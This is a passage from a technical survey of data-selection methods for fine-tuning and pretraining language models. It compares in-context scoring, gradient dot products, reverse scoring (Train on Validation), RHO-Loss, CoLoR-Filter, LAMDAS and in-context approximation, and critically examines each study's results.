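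Dai and colleagues tested the idea on two GPT-style models and six text-classification datasets. To make fine-tuning comparable to prompting, they used the same examples (at most 32) in the same order for both. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, with one step per example. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across the datasets rose from 55% to 64% with fine-tuning and to 76% with prompting. Prompting also corrected about 86% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected.

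That overlap is not strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because prompting corrected most errors anyway. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the original model was right 70.5% of the time and the prompted model 92.7%. Prompting therefore fixed at least 75% of all the original errors, compared with 92% of those that fine-tuning fixed.

Dai and colleagues also compared how the two methods changed the attention layers' outputs. The cosine similarity between the changes averaged 0.19, versus almost zero for random changes.

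### Objections from real models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in that similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output to the same length before subtracting the original output, which leaves part of the original in the result and makes unrelated changes look alike. Deutch and colleagues show that two random changes of a suitable size get a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the average similarity for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

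An untrained model, which can't learn from examples in a prompt, scored about as high as a trained one on the first measure. Both averaged 0.09 over the five datasets for which Deutch and colleagues report both results. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention patterns, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. The paper's claim that untrained models score at least as high is therefore true only for the first measure.

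Deutch and colleagues also point out that each layer depends only on the layers below it when a model processes a prompt, whereas in training the gradient for a layer also depends on the layers above it. They tried a variant of gradient descent that updates each layer using that layer's own early prediction of the next token. This raised the similarity of the outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and that of the attention patterns from 0.27 to 0.34. These values are still low, and the variant's much larger updates may explain part of the increase.

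*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raises another objection. Rearranging the examples in a prompt changes a model's predictions, but a gradient averaged over a batch is the same in any order. Deutch and colleagues reply that order also matters in training if the model trains on one example at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' work. Shen and colleagues had tested this on LLaMA-7B and found that prompting was still considerably more sensitive to order. The objection matters little for Nuggets, which puts only one candidate in each prompt.

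Shen and colleagues also criticise the theoretical work showing that a Transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent as it reads. In one such construction, a model of LLaMA's size would need more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. Much of the supporting evidence comes from small models trained specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, whereas language models pick up this ability from ordinary text.

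Shen and colleagues compared the ten most probable next tokens from prompted and fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-7B. These overlapped much less than the top ten from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. But the experiment is a poor test of whether prompting resembles a single small training step, because the fine-tuned copies had trained for 200 epochs on no more than eight examples, which almost guarantees overfitting. Their accuracy at sorting news stories by topic was only 42% after training on eight examples, compared with 69% after 512.

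*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) makes a comparison closer to what in-context scoring assumes. Llama 3.2 1B was given a passage either in the prompt or through one gradient step, then tested on related questions. On SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer, accuracy was 87.7% with the prompt and 47.3% after the step. On next-word prediction in Wikipedia articles, the figures were 43.0% and 29.1%. Further training designed to make single steps more effective raised the one-step results to 58.6% and 37.2%. Such training can therefore narrow the gap between a gradient step and prompting, but the gap is large in an ordinary pretrained model.

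The gap between the effect of prompting with an example and the effect of training on it is probably largest when the model can copy from the prompt. In-context scores should therefore overstate the training value of a candidate that contains an anchor's answer. For other candidates, the gap does not necessarily change their ranking.

### Exact equivalence and its limits

More recent theory answers the complaint about the missing softmax and MLP layers. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the output of an attention layer for one token. Call this output *a* without the candidate in the prompt and *a* + *d* with it. The MLP that follows begins by multiplying its input by a matrix *W*. Now change that matrix by

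$$\Delta W = \frac{(W d)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Then $(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa + Wd = W(a+d)$, so the altered MLP gives exactly the same output without the candidate as the original gives with it. The result holds for any kind of attention. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the layers of current models such as Gemma and Llama, and to whole networks. On Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, the altered model without a prompt gave almost the same next-token probabilities as the original with one.

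This equivalence is exact, but it doesn't make prompting equivalent to training. *a* and *d* depend on the token the model is processing, so the weight change does too, and Goldwaser and colleagues recomputed it for every new token. With 1,000 anchors and answers of 100 tokens, one candidate would correspond to 100,000 different sets of weight changes, whereas a training step makes one set that applies to every anchor.

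The formula would also work for any *d*, including one produced by a gibberish prompt. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers every prompt and even untrained models, and that one can rewrite any series of weight changes as gradient descent on some loss. Their evidence that this loss resembles the one used in training comes from small Transformers trained on linear regression, where the changes implied by the prompt pointed in much the same direction as real gradient steps and reduced the test error similarly. In the same setting, they fitted one fixed weight change to as many as 100 queries, and it also worked quite well on new ones. Such a fixed change would be closer to a training step, but they didn't test it on a language model.

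### Comparing the two rankings directly

Jiao and colleagues avoided the theoretical dispute by computing in-context, one-step and dot-product scores for the same candidates and comparing the rankings. They used Pythia-1b and Llama-3.2-3B, with 100 anchors from Alpaca. The candidates came from Alpaca, two sets of question-answering tasks (with and without an accompanying document), and pretraining text split into 256-token pieces.

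These are the Spearman rank correlations, with Pythia-1b first and Llama-3.2-3B second:

| Candidates | Golden score and dot product | Golden score and one-step score | One-step score and dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.73, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.78, 0.57 |
| Questions only | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.78, 0.87 |
| Questions with a document | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.88 |
| Pretraining text | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.63 |

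If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, two rankings with a correlation of 0.73 put about 77% of randomly chosen pairs of candidates in the same order, and a correlation of 0.54 gives about 69%. For candidates from outside Alpaca, the golden score and the dot product would agree on 52% to 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The dot product tracked the one-step score for every kind of candidate, so the first-order approximation is not the main problem. The disagreement is between the effect of putting an example in the prompt and the effect of training on it. A likely reason is that pretraining text does not show the model how to answer an instruction, but a training step on it still changes the weights.

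Even the Alpaca results don't fit the theory very well. If golden scores and dot products agreed only because prompting resembles a training step, the golden score should track the one-step score more closely than it tracks the dot product. In a simple linear model, the correlation between the golden score and the dot product would equal the golden score's correlation with the one-step score multiplied by the one-step score's correlation with the dot product. That gives about 0.48 for Pythia and 0.21 for Llama, but the actual values are 0.73 and 0.54.

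Noise may be part of the explanation. *In-Context Probing Approximates Influence Function for Data Valuation* (Jiao, Gao and Xiong, 2024), an earlier version of the study, notes that many one-step scores bunch near 1, which blurs their ranking. But golden scores and dot products may also both depend on something simpler, such as the format or length of the candidate's answer. The earlier version tested only Alpaca, and the later results don't fully support the claim in its title.

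Prompting could also agree with the dot product and still be inaccurate, since the dot product barely predicted the results of retraining in the LoRIF experiments. Jiao and colleagues' results show only when prompting can replace the dot product.

### Similar texts and a simpler task

Jiao and colleagues next kept the type of task fixed and varied how similar the candidates and anchors were, measuring similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts using the internal representations of the language model BERT. As the texts became less similar, golden scores agreed less with dot products, while one-step scores continued to agree with dot products. When the tasks differed, choosing more similar texts did not help.

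The top five candidates each method chose for a single anchor fit the suspicion that in-context scores such as the golden score reward matching formats, though one anchor proves little. The anchor asks for an array of the first ten prime numbers, and its answer begins "Here is" and restates the request. Both methods ranked the anchor itself first, since it was still in the pool. The answers to all five in-context choices begin with "Here is", including one that generates a random password. Only three of the five gradient-based choices have answers that begin this way, but the four besides the anchor are all programming tasks.

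These results raise a concern about a newer method in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026). It measures how much easier other examples become for the model when a candidate is in the prompt, and gives more weight to examples that are semantically distant from the candidate, in order to reward generalisation rather than similarity. If the pattern that Jiao and colleagues found also holds there, the method gives the most weight to the pairs for which prompting predicts training least well.

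The last of their correlation experiments used linear regression, where task and content are easy to separate. Each example is a vector *x* and a number $y = w^\top x$. The hidden vector *w* defines the task, and *x* is the content. They used a Transformer with 9.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained on such problems, and took the drop in squared error as the in-context score.

In-context scores agreed well with dot products when the candidate and the test example had the same *w*, unless their inputs were very different. With different values of *w*, agreement was low. When both *w* and the inputs varied, similar inputs could partly make up for a difference in task, which had not happened with text. A model trained specifically for in-context learning should be a favourable case for the theory, so the messiness of language is unlikely to explain the failure across tasks.

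The agreement also broke down as the number of examples in the prompt increased from 1 to 40, perhaps because examples in a group interact. This may also be a problem for Data Whisperer, which tests ten candidates in one prompt, though it scores them differently.

### Fine-tuning on each selection

Similar rankings should select equally good training data, so Jiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-1b on Alpaca examples chosen by each method. They grouped the examples by golden score and formed groups of the same sizes from the dot-product ranking. From each group they drew 700 examples at random. The table sets the golden-score win rates given earlier beside those for the dot product. Each compares a fine-tuned model with the original Pythia-1b on AlpacaEval:

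| Golden score, or matching dot-product rank | Chosen by golden score | Chosen by dot product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or below | 56.65 | 54.54 |
| Above 0.5 | 62.12 | 62.09 |
| Above 0.8 | 61.42 | 64.02 |
| Above 0.85 | 62.26 | 62.98 |
| Above 0.9 | 51.77 | 56.00 |

The two methods produced similar models, but that is weak evidence that they rank examples similarly. The golden score's win rates barely change between "above 0.5" and "above 0.85", and the dot product's change by less than two points. Any two rankings that keep the bad examples near the bottom would give about the same results over this range.

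The group scoring above 0.5 is also almost the whole dataset (47,816 examples, or 92% of Alpaca, in the 2024 version of the study), so 700 examples drawn from it are close to a random sample. Neither method's stricter selections clearly beat that sample. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so even the dot product's 4.2-point lead with examples scoring above 0.9 is inconclusive.

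The leading method also changed between versions. In the 2024 version, the golden score led by 1.4 points with a cutoff of 0.8 and by 1.0 with a cutoff of 0.85. In the later version, the dot product led by 2.6 and 0.7 points at the same cutoffs.

Both methods did badly with the highest-ranked examples. A shortage of examples can't be the cause, because the sample sizes were equal. Only 792 examples score above 0.9 in the 2024 version, so these may be too similar. A developer who uses only the highest-scoring examples could therefore end up with a worse model than one who excludes the lowest-scoring ones.

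The overlap between the selections is better evidence of agreement, though the agreement is partial. Above the 0.8 threshold, 71% of the examples the two methods selected in the 2024 version were the same, while two unrelated rankings would share about 39%.

Scoring Alpaca with Pythia-1b took 10 GPU hours for the golden score and 90 for the dot product. The dot product should need fewer operations, even with only 100 anchors, because it takes just one gradient per example. Ninety hours comes to about six seconds per gradient, which is very slow for a model of this size. The program may have recomputed gradients for every pair of candidate and anchor instead of storing them. Jiao and colleagues' timings are therefore not a good reason to expect prompting to take less compute in general.

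### How far other attribution methods agree

Besides in-context scoring, developers use other methods that take less compute than gradients, such as ranking examples by shared words or by the similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent a text's meaning. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods came from four families: loss gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, producing 35 models, and scored 1,000 random documents for each.

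They measured agreement between two methods in three ways. First, they checked whether the vectors each method uses to represent documents place the same documents close together. Second, they computed the rank correlation between the two methods' scores. Third, they took random pairs of documents and tested how often one method's scores predicted which document the other method ranked higher.

Methods from the same family usually represented documents similarly, but their scores often correlated only moderately. Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word-overlap and embedding methods. Correlations between gradient-based and embedding-based scores were negligible. These patterns changed little across base models.

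Even gradient methods can disagree with each other on general instruction data, where people most often want to select examples. On the OLMo 2 instruction-tuning mixture, pairwise accuracy between Adam-adjusted gradients, as in LESS, and a version of influence functions was only 56%, which was 11 to 20 points lower than on the other four datasets.

Schoenegger and Roth report that plain gradient similarity and influence functions had negligible rank correlation but high pairwise accuracy, and suggest that two methods can agree on individual comparisons without agreeing on the whole ranking. This conclusion needs care, because agreement on random pairs from the whole pool does reflect agreement on the whole ranking. If two methods order 75% of pairs the same way, their Kendall rank correlation is 0.5.

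This is probably because the test fits a new predictor for each test example, which can learn to reverse a ranking, so two exactly opposite rankings would get a pairwise accuracy of 100%. If the methods agree for some test examples and disagree strongly for others, the correlations cancel out while the accuracy stays high. A developer selecting data would have to know when to reverse the ranking, so high pairwise accuracy alone doesn't make one method a safe replacement for another.

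Schoenegger and Roth did not include in-context scoring. The agreement of roughly 69% to 77% between golden scores and dot products on Alpaca would be high for two methods from different families, but Jiao and colleagues combined the scores over 100 anchors, which averages out much of the disagreement on individual anchors. Schoenegger and Roth instead compared the rankings separately for each test example.

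## Scoring candidates after the model has seen the anchors

Nuggets puts a candidate in the prompt and measures the model's loss on every anchor. A developer can also do the reverse by training the model on the anchors, or putting them in the prompt, and measuring how much the loss on each candidate falls. This drop is the candidate's reverse score. Reverse scoring takes much less compute because the developer trains on the anchors only once for all the candidates.

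### Why the two directions agree

The gradient dot product is the same whichever example comes first. A small training step on candidate *z* lowers the loss on anchor *a* by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell(a)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$, and an equally small step on *a* lowers the loss on *z* by the same amount. Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari (2026), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, extend this to a whole anchor set. Let $\theta_z$ be the weights after one step on the candidate, and $\theta_A$ the weights after one step on the average loss of all *m* anchors. Then

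$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\ell(a_j;\theta)-\ell(a_j;\theta_z)\big] \;\approx\; \ell(z;\theta)-\ell(z;\theta_A)$$

The left side needs a separate training step for every candidate. The right side needs one step in total.

The two sides are only approximately equal because their second-order errors differ. The error on the left is largest for candidates with large gradients. The error on the right depends on the average anchor gradient, which is the same for all candidates and usually smaller than a single example's gradient because the anchors' gradients partly cancel. Adam also makes the two sides differ because it rescales a step on the anchors differently from a step on the candidate.

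Bayes' rule gives a second argument, which does not require the changes to be small. Suppose a single joint distribution covers the anchor answer *a* and the candidate answer *c*. Then

$$\log p(a\mid c)-\log p(a) \;=\; \log\frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)} \;=\; \log p(c\mid a)-\log p(c)$$

For example, let *p*(*a*) = 0.2, *p*(*c*) = 0.1 and *p*(*a*, *c*) = 0.04. Seeing the candidate raises the anchor's probability from 0.2 to 0.04 ÷ 0.1 = 0.4. Seeing the anchor raises the candidate's probability from 0.1 to 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2. Both probabilities double, so both log-probabilities rise by 0.69.

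Real language models satisfy this only roughly. A model computes *p*(*a* | *c*) from a text in which the candidate comes first and *p*(*c* | *a*) from a text in which the anchor comes first, and the two need not fit one joint distribution. If the model in the example gave *p*(*c* | *a*) = 0.15 instead of 0.2, the joint probability would be 0.04 in one order and 0.03 in the other. Training on the anchors isn't exact Bayesian updating either, since the result depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Because the examples are question-answer pairs, the derivation must also assume that one example's question gives no information about another's answer.

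Even for a perfectly coherent model, the reverse score can differ from the mean gain in Nuggets. Bayes' rule gives the gain for the anchor set as a whole, so a candidate that helps with two near-identical anchors gets credit roughly once, while the mean gain credits it twice. The rule also applies to total log-probabilities, whereas many methods average over tokens. Suppose the anchors raise the log-probability of a 20-token answer by 2 and that of a 200-token answer by 4. The longer answer gains more in total, but the shorter one gains more per token (0.1 compared with 0.02).

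### The saving in compute

Jain and colleagues scored 32,768 candidates with 1,024 anchors. Nuggets would need a forward pass for each candidate-anchor pair, or 33.6 million passes. Reverse scoring needs only two passes per candidate in each scoring round, one before and one after brief training on the anchors, or 65,536 passes per round. If training on an example takes as much compute as three forward passes, ToV's full four-round procedure takes the equivalent of about 324,000 passes, roughly a hundredth of the pairwise total.

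The reduction in computation is smaller compared with gradient methods, because these also process examples individually rather than in pairs. When Jain and colleagues ran ToV and LESS on the same machine for instruction tuning, ToV took 2 hours 3 minutes and LESS took 4 hours 5 minutes. ToV also used less disk space (1.84 GB, compared with 4.9 GB for LESS) because it doesn't store gradients.

Reverse scoring gives each candidate one number for the whole anchor set, so a developer can't compute a golden score or see which anchors a candidate helps with. Balancing several tasks would require training a separate copy of the model on each task's anchors. With seven tasks, that would mean eight passes per candidate in each round instead of two, which is still far fewer than one per anchor.

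### Train on Validation

For instruction tuning, Jain and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, a pool of 36,864 candidates and 1,024 anchors. The main version of ToV works as follows:

1. Set aside 4,096 random candidates as a base set and train the model on them for one epoch.
2. Copy the model and train the copy on the anchors for one epoch, at a tenth of the learning rate.
3. Run both versions on each of the other 32,768 candidates and record the change.
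4. Discard the copy, train the original on the base set for another epoch, and repeat steps 2 and 3. After four epochs, average each candidate's four scores.

The base set serves the same purpose as the warm-up run in LESS. The low learning rate in step 2 keeps the change small enough for the first-order approximation to hold.

To score a candidate, ToV subtracts each answer token's log-probability before the anchor training from its log-probability afterward. Jain and colleagues tried three ways to combine these changes: averaging them, averaging their absolute values, and averaging them with negative changes set to zero. If the changes for a two-token answer are +0.5 and −0.3, the three scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25.

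Only the plain average follows from the symmetry argument. If training on the anchors makes a candidate's answer less probable, training on the candidate should make the anchors less probable too, but the absolute-change version gives this candidate a high score. All three versions still beat random selection, so some of the benefit may come from finding examples that the anchors affect at all, which is closer to measuring relevance than influence.

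Averages over a few tokens vary more than averages over many, so short examples would be overrepresented at the top of the ranking. ToV therefore sorts the candidates by length into ten bins of equal size and takes the same number of top-scoring examples from each.

Half of the selected examples come from the top of the ranking, and the other half are chosen at random from the base set. Jain and colleagues include the random half to add variety and to keep the final training set closer to the situation that the scores describe, which is adding one example to a random pool. If all the selected examples were top-scoring, each would join a very different set from the one on which its score was based.

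They tested ToV in five settings, with anchors and test data always from the same source. The sources were SlimOrca, a dataset of instructions with GPT-4 answers, and the two versions of Alpaca. The table compares ToV, with half its selection random, to LESS when each selected 8,192 examples. The last column shows which way of selecting worked better for ToV in most of its own comparisons:

| Anchors and test data | Candidate pool | Lower test loss | Better selection for ToV |
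|---|---|---|---|
| SlimOrca | All three datasets | ToV | Top scorers only |
| SlimOrca | Both versions of Alpaca | LESS, slightly | Top scorers only |
| SlimOrca | SlimOrca | ToV | Half random |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | All three datasets | ToV | Half random |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | SlimOrca and original Alpaca | ToV | Half random |

ToV beat LESS in four of the five settings. These results are averages over ten runs with freshly drawn data, which makes them much better evidence than the single runs common in this field. In some cases, choosing examples with ToV lowered the test loss as much as doubling the number of random examples.

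The comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the scores, because LESS selected only its top-scoring examples, while half of ToV's selection was random. The random half may account for part of ToV's lead in the last three settings. It can't explain ToV's win in the first setting, because it made ToV's result worse there. LESS's narrow win in the second setting might have disappeared if ToV had used only top-scoring examples.

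Jain and colleagues also tested ToV on a simpler task, deciding whether each word in a text belongs to a person's name. They used a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa-base, and six combinations of datasets. ToV consistently beat random selection, while LESS did not. ToV's lower loss came with a higher F1, a standard measure of labelling accuracy. For instruction tuning they report only test loss, so it is unclear whether models trained on examples selected with ToV also give better answers.

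### From reverse scores to influence functions

Jain and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, reverse scores match influence functions. They start with an ideal score, which is the difference in anchor loss between a model trained on the base set and one trained on the base set plus the candidate, averaged over the training run. For a base set of *m* examples, this difference is typically proportional to 1/*m*. They first show that a first-order formula approximates it with an error of at most a constant times 1/*m*². They assume that the training loss curves upwards along the whole run and that its curvature changes smoothly.

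The next result shows that the scores ToV actually computes are also close to a first-order formula if the learning rate on the anchors is small. The bound on the error shrinks with the square of that learning rate, so making the rate ten times smaller makes the scores about ten times smaller but the error bound a hundred times smaller.

The link to influence functions appears in a variant called Parallel ToV. It trains two models on the base set side by side and gives one of them a small extra step on the anchors after every epoch. Unlike the main version, it keeps these extra steps. If training converges to a proper minimum, the Parallel ToV score (divided by the number of anchors) and the ideal score both approach

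$$\frac{1}{m}\,\nabla L(A)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

This is the influence function, although ToV never computes a Hessian. The inverse Hessian comes from the repeated training on the base set. After each extra step, that training pulls the model back towards its minimum, quickly in directions with high curvature and slowly in flat ones. The earlier example with two weights shows how this works. With a learning rate of 0.1, a training step shrinks a displacement to 60% of its size where the curvature is 4, and to 95% where it is 0.5. Adding up what remains of all the earlier extra steps gives

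$$0.1\,(1+0.6+0.6^2+\dots)=0.25, \qquad 0.1\,(1+0.95+0.95^2+\dots)=2$$

These are 1/4 and 1/0.5, exactly the factors by which the inverse Hessian multiplies the two gradients.

The main version discards the extra steps, so its score doesn't account for curvature, and the theorem about influence functions is not a reason to trust it. To first order, it computes a sum of gradient dot products over several checkpoints, much like TracIn. It still did better than Parallel ToV in most of the instruction-tuning comparisons. Jain and colleagues suggest that this is because the two parallel runs drift further apart than the theory allows, especially in a large model.

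They also acknowledge that fine-tuning a large model is unlikely to reach a proper minimum. A further theorem shows that the Parallel ToV score and the ideal score again agree after long training in a linear model with more weights than base examples. In this model, a candidate scores high if correcting the model's errors on it and on the anchors would change the weights similarly in directions that the base set leaves undetermined. This model may describe fine-tuning better, but the theorem requires a squared loss and features that do not change during training.

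### RHO-Loss and CoLoR-Filter

RHO-Loss, which Mindermann and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the Bayesian argument during training. Let $D_t$ be the data that the model has trained on so far. For candidate *z*, Bayes' rule gives

$$L(A;\,\theta(D_t\cup z)) = \ell(z;\,\theta(D_t\cup A)) - \ell(z;\,\theta(D_t)) + L(A;\,\theta(D_t))$$

with all losses as totals. The last term is the same for every candidate, so the best candidate is the one whose loss would fall most if the model also trained on the anchors. Computing this exactly would mean retraining on $D_t$ and the anchors at every step. RHO-Loss uses a fixed reference model instead, trained once on the anchors alone:

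$$s_{\text{RHO}}(z)=\ell(z;\theta_t)-\ell(z;\theta(A))$$

The score is high when an example is hard for the current model and easy for the reference model. Random characters are hard for both models, and an example that the current model has already learned is easy for both, so neither scores well.

Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, in *CoLoR-Filter* (2024), adapted this idea to choosing pretraining data. They train a small "prior" model on general text and fine-tune a copy of it on the anchors. The score of a document *x* is the drop in its loss from the first model to the second:

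$$s_{\text{CoLoR}}(x)=\log p(x\mid\theta_{\text{prior}+A})-\log p(x\mid\theta_{\text{prior}})$$

Because neither model changes during selection, many machines can score documents at the same time, and several training runs can use the same scores. RHO-Loss, by contrast, has to keep re-scoring candidates with the model being trained.

In one experiment, the anchors were training questions with correct answers from eight multiple-choice tests. Brandfonbrener and colleagues selected 3.1 billion tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, choosing one document in 16. They then trained models with 150 million parameters and measured their average accuracy on the eight tests:

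| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 46.3 |
| Random, with eight times as much data | 47.1 |
| Lowest loss under the anchor-tuned model alone | 46.0 |
| RHO-Loss, reference model trained only on anchors | 46.1 |
| RHO-Loss, reference model pretrained on general text first | 48.5 |
| DSIR, which matches word frequencies | 48.3 |
| CoLoR-Filter | 49.1 |

Without the step that subtracts the prior model's loss, the method favours text that is easy to predict for any reason, and it did no better than random selection. The reference model also needs training on broader data, since one trained only on 7.4 million tokens of anchors was useless for this purpose. CoLoR-Filter's lead over DSIR is small, though, given that DSIR uses no language model. CoLoR-Filter's accuracy was also lower than random selection's on two of the eight tests, BoolQ and WinoGrande, although the results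 on those were noisy.

In its main results, CoLoR-Filter used the 150-million-parameter scorers to choose data for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The larger model, trained on one document in every 64, matched a model trained on 25 billion randomly selected tokens. It needed 25 times less data when the target was books and 11 times less when the target was the eight tests.

The savings in compute are smaller, because the two scoring models must process 64 tokens for every token they select. Brandfonbrener and colleagues calculate that a selection rate of one in 16 reduces total compute fivefold for books and at least 2.5-fold for the tests. Applying their formula to the one-in-64 selections gives reductions of only about 2.7-fold and 1.2-fold. The stricter selection is therefore worthwhile mainly when training data are scarce or when many training runs share the scores.

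CoLoR-Filter gave no benefit when the anchors came from C4 itself, and RHO-Loss gave very little. Similarly, ToV improved only slightly on random selection when the anchors and candidates both came from SlimOrca. It is hard to do better than random selection when the pool already matches the target.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tried updating both scoring models as the selection grew, which should make repeated selection of the same kind of text less likely. Training became unstable, the model fine-tuned on the anchors began to forget them, and the result was worse than random selection. CoLoR-Filter therefore uses a fixed anchor-trained model, as RHO-Loss does. Because it scores each document separately, it can select two nearly identical documents if both score well, so it works best on a pool without duplicates.

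### LAMDAS and the learned prefix

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDAS*, neither fine-tune the model on the anchors nor put them in the prompt. They use prefix tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a short set of extra vectors that the model processes along with the text. This prefix, *C*, is trained to make the anchors as probable as possible. The score of a candidate *y* is then a likelihood ratio:

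$$s_{\text{LAMDAS}}(y)=\frac{p(y\mid C)}{p(y)}$$

LAMDAS keeps every candidate that the prefix makes more probable, which means a score above 1. Scoring each candidate takes two passes, regardless of the number of anchors. The prefix has far fewer trainable parameters than the model, so it should be less likely to memorise a small anchor set.

Wu and colleagues treat selection as classifying whether a candidate belongs to the same domain as the anchors. They point out that, by a standard theorem in statistics, a likelihood ratio is the best possible test for telling two known distributions apart. That theorem is about recognising the domain, and it doesn't show that a typical example from the domain is useful to train on. The most typical examples may be the ones the model already handles well.

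In their pretraining experiment, Wu and colleagues continued training Qwen2.5 models on code and tested them on six coding measures. With LAMDAS selecting 75% less data, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score was 24.7% higher than after training on the full dataset. DsDm, the method based on datamodels, improved the score by 20.2% with the same amount of data as LAMDAS. The average scores were 35.8 for LAMDAS and 34.5 for DsDm, so most of the improvement came from filtering the data at all, and much less from choosing LAMDAS over DsDm.

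### In-context approximation

Zhang and colleagues combine the Bayesian argument with prompting. Their in-context approximation (ICA) starts from the same equation as RHO-Loss but puts anchors in the prompt instead of training a reference model on them:

$$s_{\text{ICA}}(z)=\ell(z;\theta_t)-\ell(z\mid A_z;\theta_t)$$

Here $A_z$ contains only the three anchors whose embeddings are closest to the candidate's, because the whole anchor set would not fit in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues justify replacing fine-tuning with in-context learning by citing work that describes in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, so the doubts about that comparison also apply to ICA.

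Choosing the nearest anchors probably helps, since Jiao and colleagues found that prompting predicts the effect of training best when the two texts are similar. But each candidate is then scored against different anchors. A candidate that closely resembles three anchors can score high because the model copies from them, even if training on it would help little with the rest of the anchor set.

ICA uses its scores to weight the examples in each training batch instead of discarding the low scorers. Zhang and colleagues compared this with filtering on Yahoo Answers data, using LLaMA-3-3B. A GPT-4o judge preferred the filtered model's answers in 40.8% of comparisons when they kept the top half of the examples, 48.7% when they kept the top quarter and 40.1% when they kept the top tenth. Reweighting was at least as good as the best of these cut-offs, and it doesn't require finding one.

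The same experiment supports using three anchors. Models trained with one, five or ten anchors in the prompt had win rates of 43.5%, 48.0% and 46.1% against the default of three. Zhang and colleagues normally compute the scores once, before training. Recomputing them helped slightly at best, as the model trained with five rounds of scoring had a win rate of 52.8% against the model trained with one round.

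Scoring added about 1.5% to the time of an ordinary fine-tuning run. One-shot scoring, as in Nuggets, added 4%, and RHO-Loss added 10%, mostly to train the reference model. One-shot scoring can't have tested every pair of training example and anchor. With about 100,000 training examples and 3,000 anchors, that would take 300 million passes, but the scoring took only 2,000 seconds on four GPUs. It must have used far fewer anchors per candidate, which may also have made its scores worse.

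### How ICA compares with the alternatives

Zhang and colleagues tested ICA with four Llama and Qwen models and three kinds of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on reference answers. The others were DPO and SimPO, which train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each kind of training used two datasets, so every average in this table covers eight comparisons. The numbers are ICA's win rates:

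| Training method | Against no reweighting | Against RHO-Loss | Against one-shot scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80.0 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| DPO | 70.1 | 50.0 | 57.2 |
| SimPO | 69.7 | 48.1 | 53.6 |

ICA's individual win rates against one-shot scoring ranged from 49.6% to 66.9%. Zhang and colleagues state that ICA won in every setting, but the 49.6%, for Qwen-3-4B with SimPO, is an exception. That result is a tie, because a win rate over 1,000 test questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. ICA beat RHO-Loss in only 8 of 24 comparisons, though the margin was usually very small whichever method won. Its advantage over RHO-Loss is that it needs less compute.

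A win means only that an answer is closer to the reference answer. The judge's instructions are to consider content, length and style, and not to choose the better answer. For a Yahoo question about whether there are sports in which it helps to be small, the reference answer is "A Jockey." The model trained with ICA answered "Polo," whereas before fine-tuning it listed gymnastics, wrestling and several other sports. The short answer matches the style of the anchors, but many people would find the long one more useful.

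Most of these results come from a single training run. For supervised fine-tuning on Yahoo Answers, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds. ICA's win rate against one-shot scoring averaged 62.6% with LLaMA-3-8B and 63.8% with Qwen-3-8B, so its advantage there is real. But the single run with LLaMA-3-8B had given 66.9%, ICA's highest win rate against one-shot scoring in the main experiments. With the same model, ICA's win rate against RHO-Loss fell from 54.0% in the single run to an average of 49.9% across the three seeds. A lead of three or four points in one of the other settings could therefore be due to chance.

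ICA nearly tied with two gradient-based methods, LESS and GREATS. GREATS estimates influence within each training batch and trains only on the best examples. To match each method's selection procedure, ICA selected the top 5% of the data before training in the comparison with LESS, and half of each batch in the comparison with GREATS. On Yahoo Answers, ICA's win rates were 51.4% and 50.9% against LESS, and 52.0% and 50.9% against GREATS. Scoring took 808 seconds with ICA, 1,004 with GREATS, and 1,394 with LESS, which also required 1,800 seconds to retrain the model.

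A test with damaged data measures accuracy directly, without a judge. Zhang and colleagues used GSM8K, set aside 1,000 clean examples as anchors, and corrupted 40% of the remaining solutions by removing steps, shuffling them or having a weaker model rewrite them. They then measured the percentage of test problems that the fine-tuned models solved:

| Training data | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
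| None | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Clean | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Corrupted | 52.8 | 62.4 |
| Corrupted, weighted by one-shot scores | 72.4 | 76.2 |
| Corrupted, weighted by RHO-Loss | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Corrupted, weighted by ICA | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| Corrupted, top 5% by LESS | 77.6 | 80.8 |
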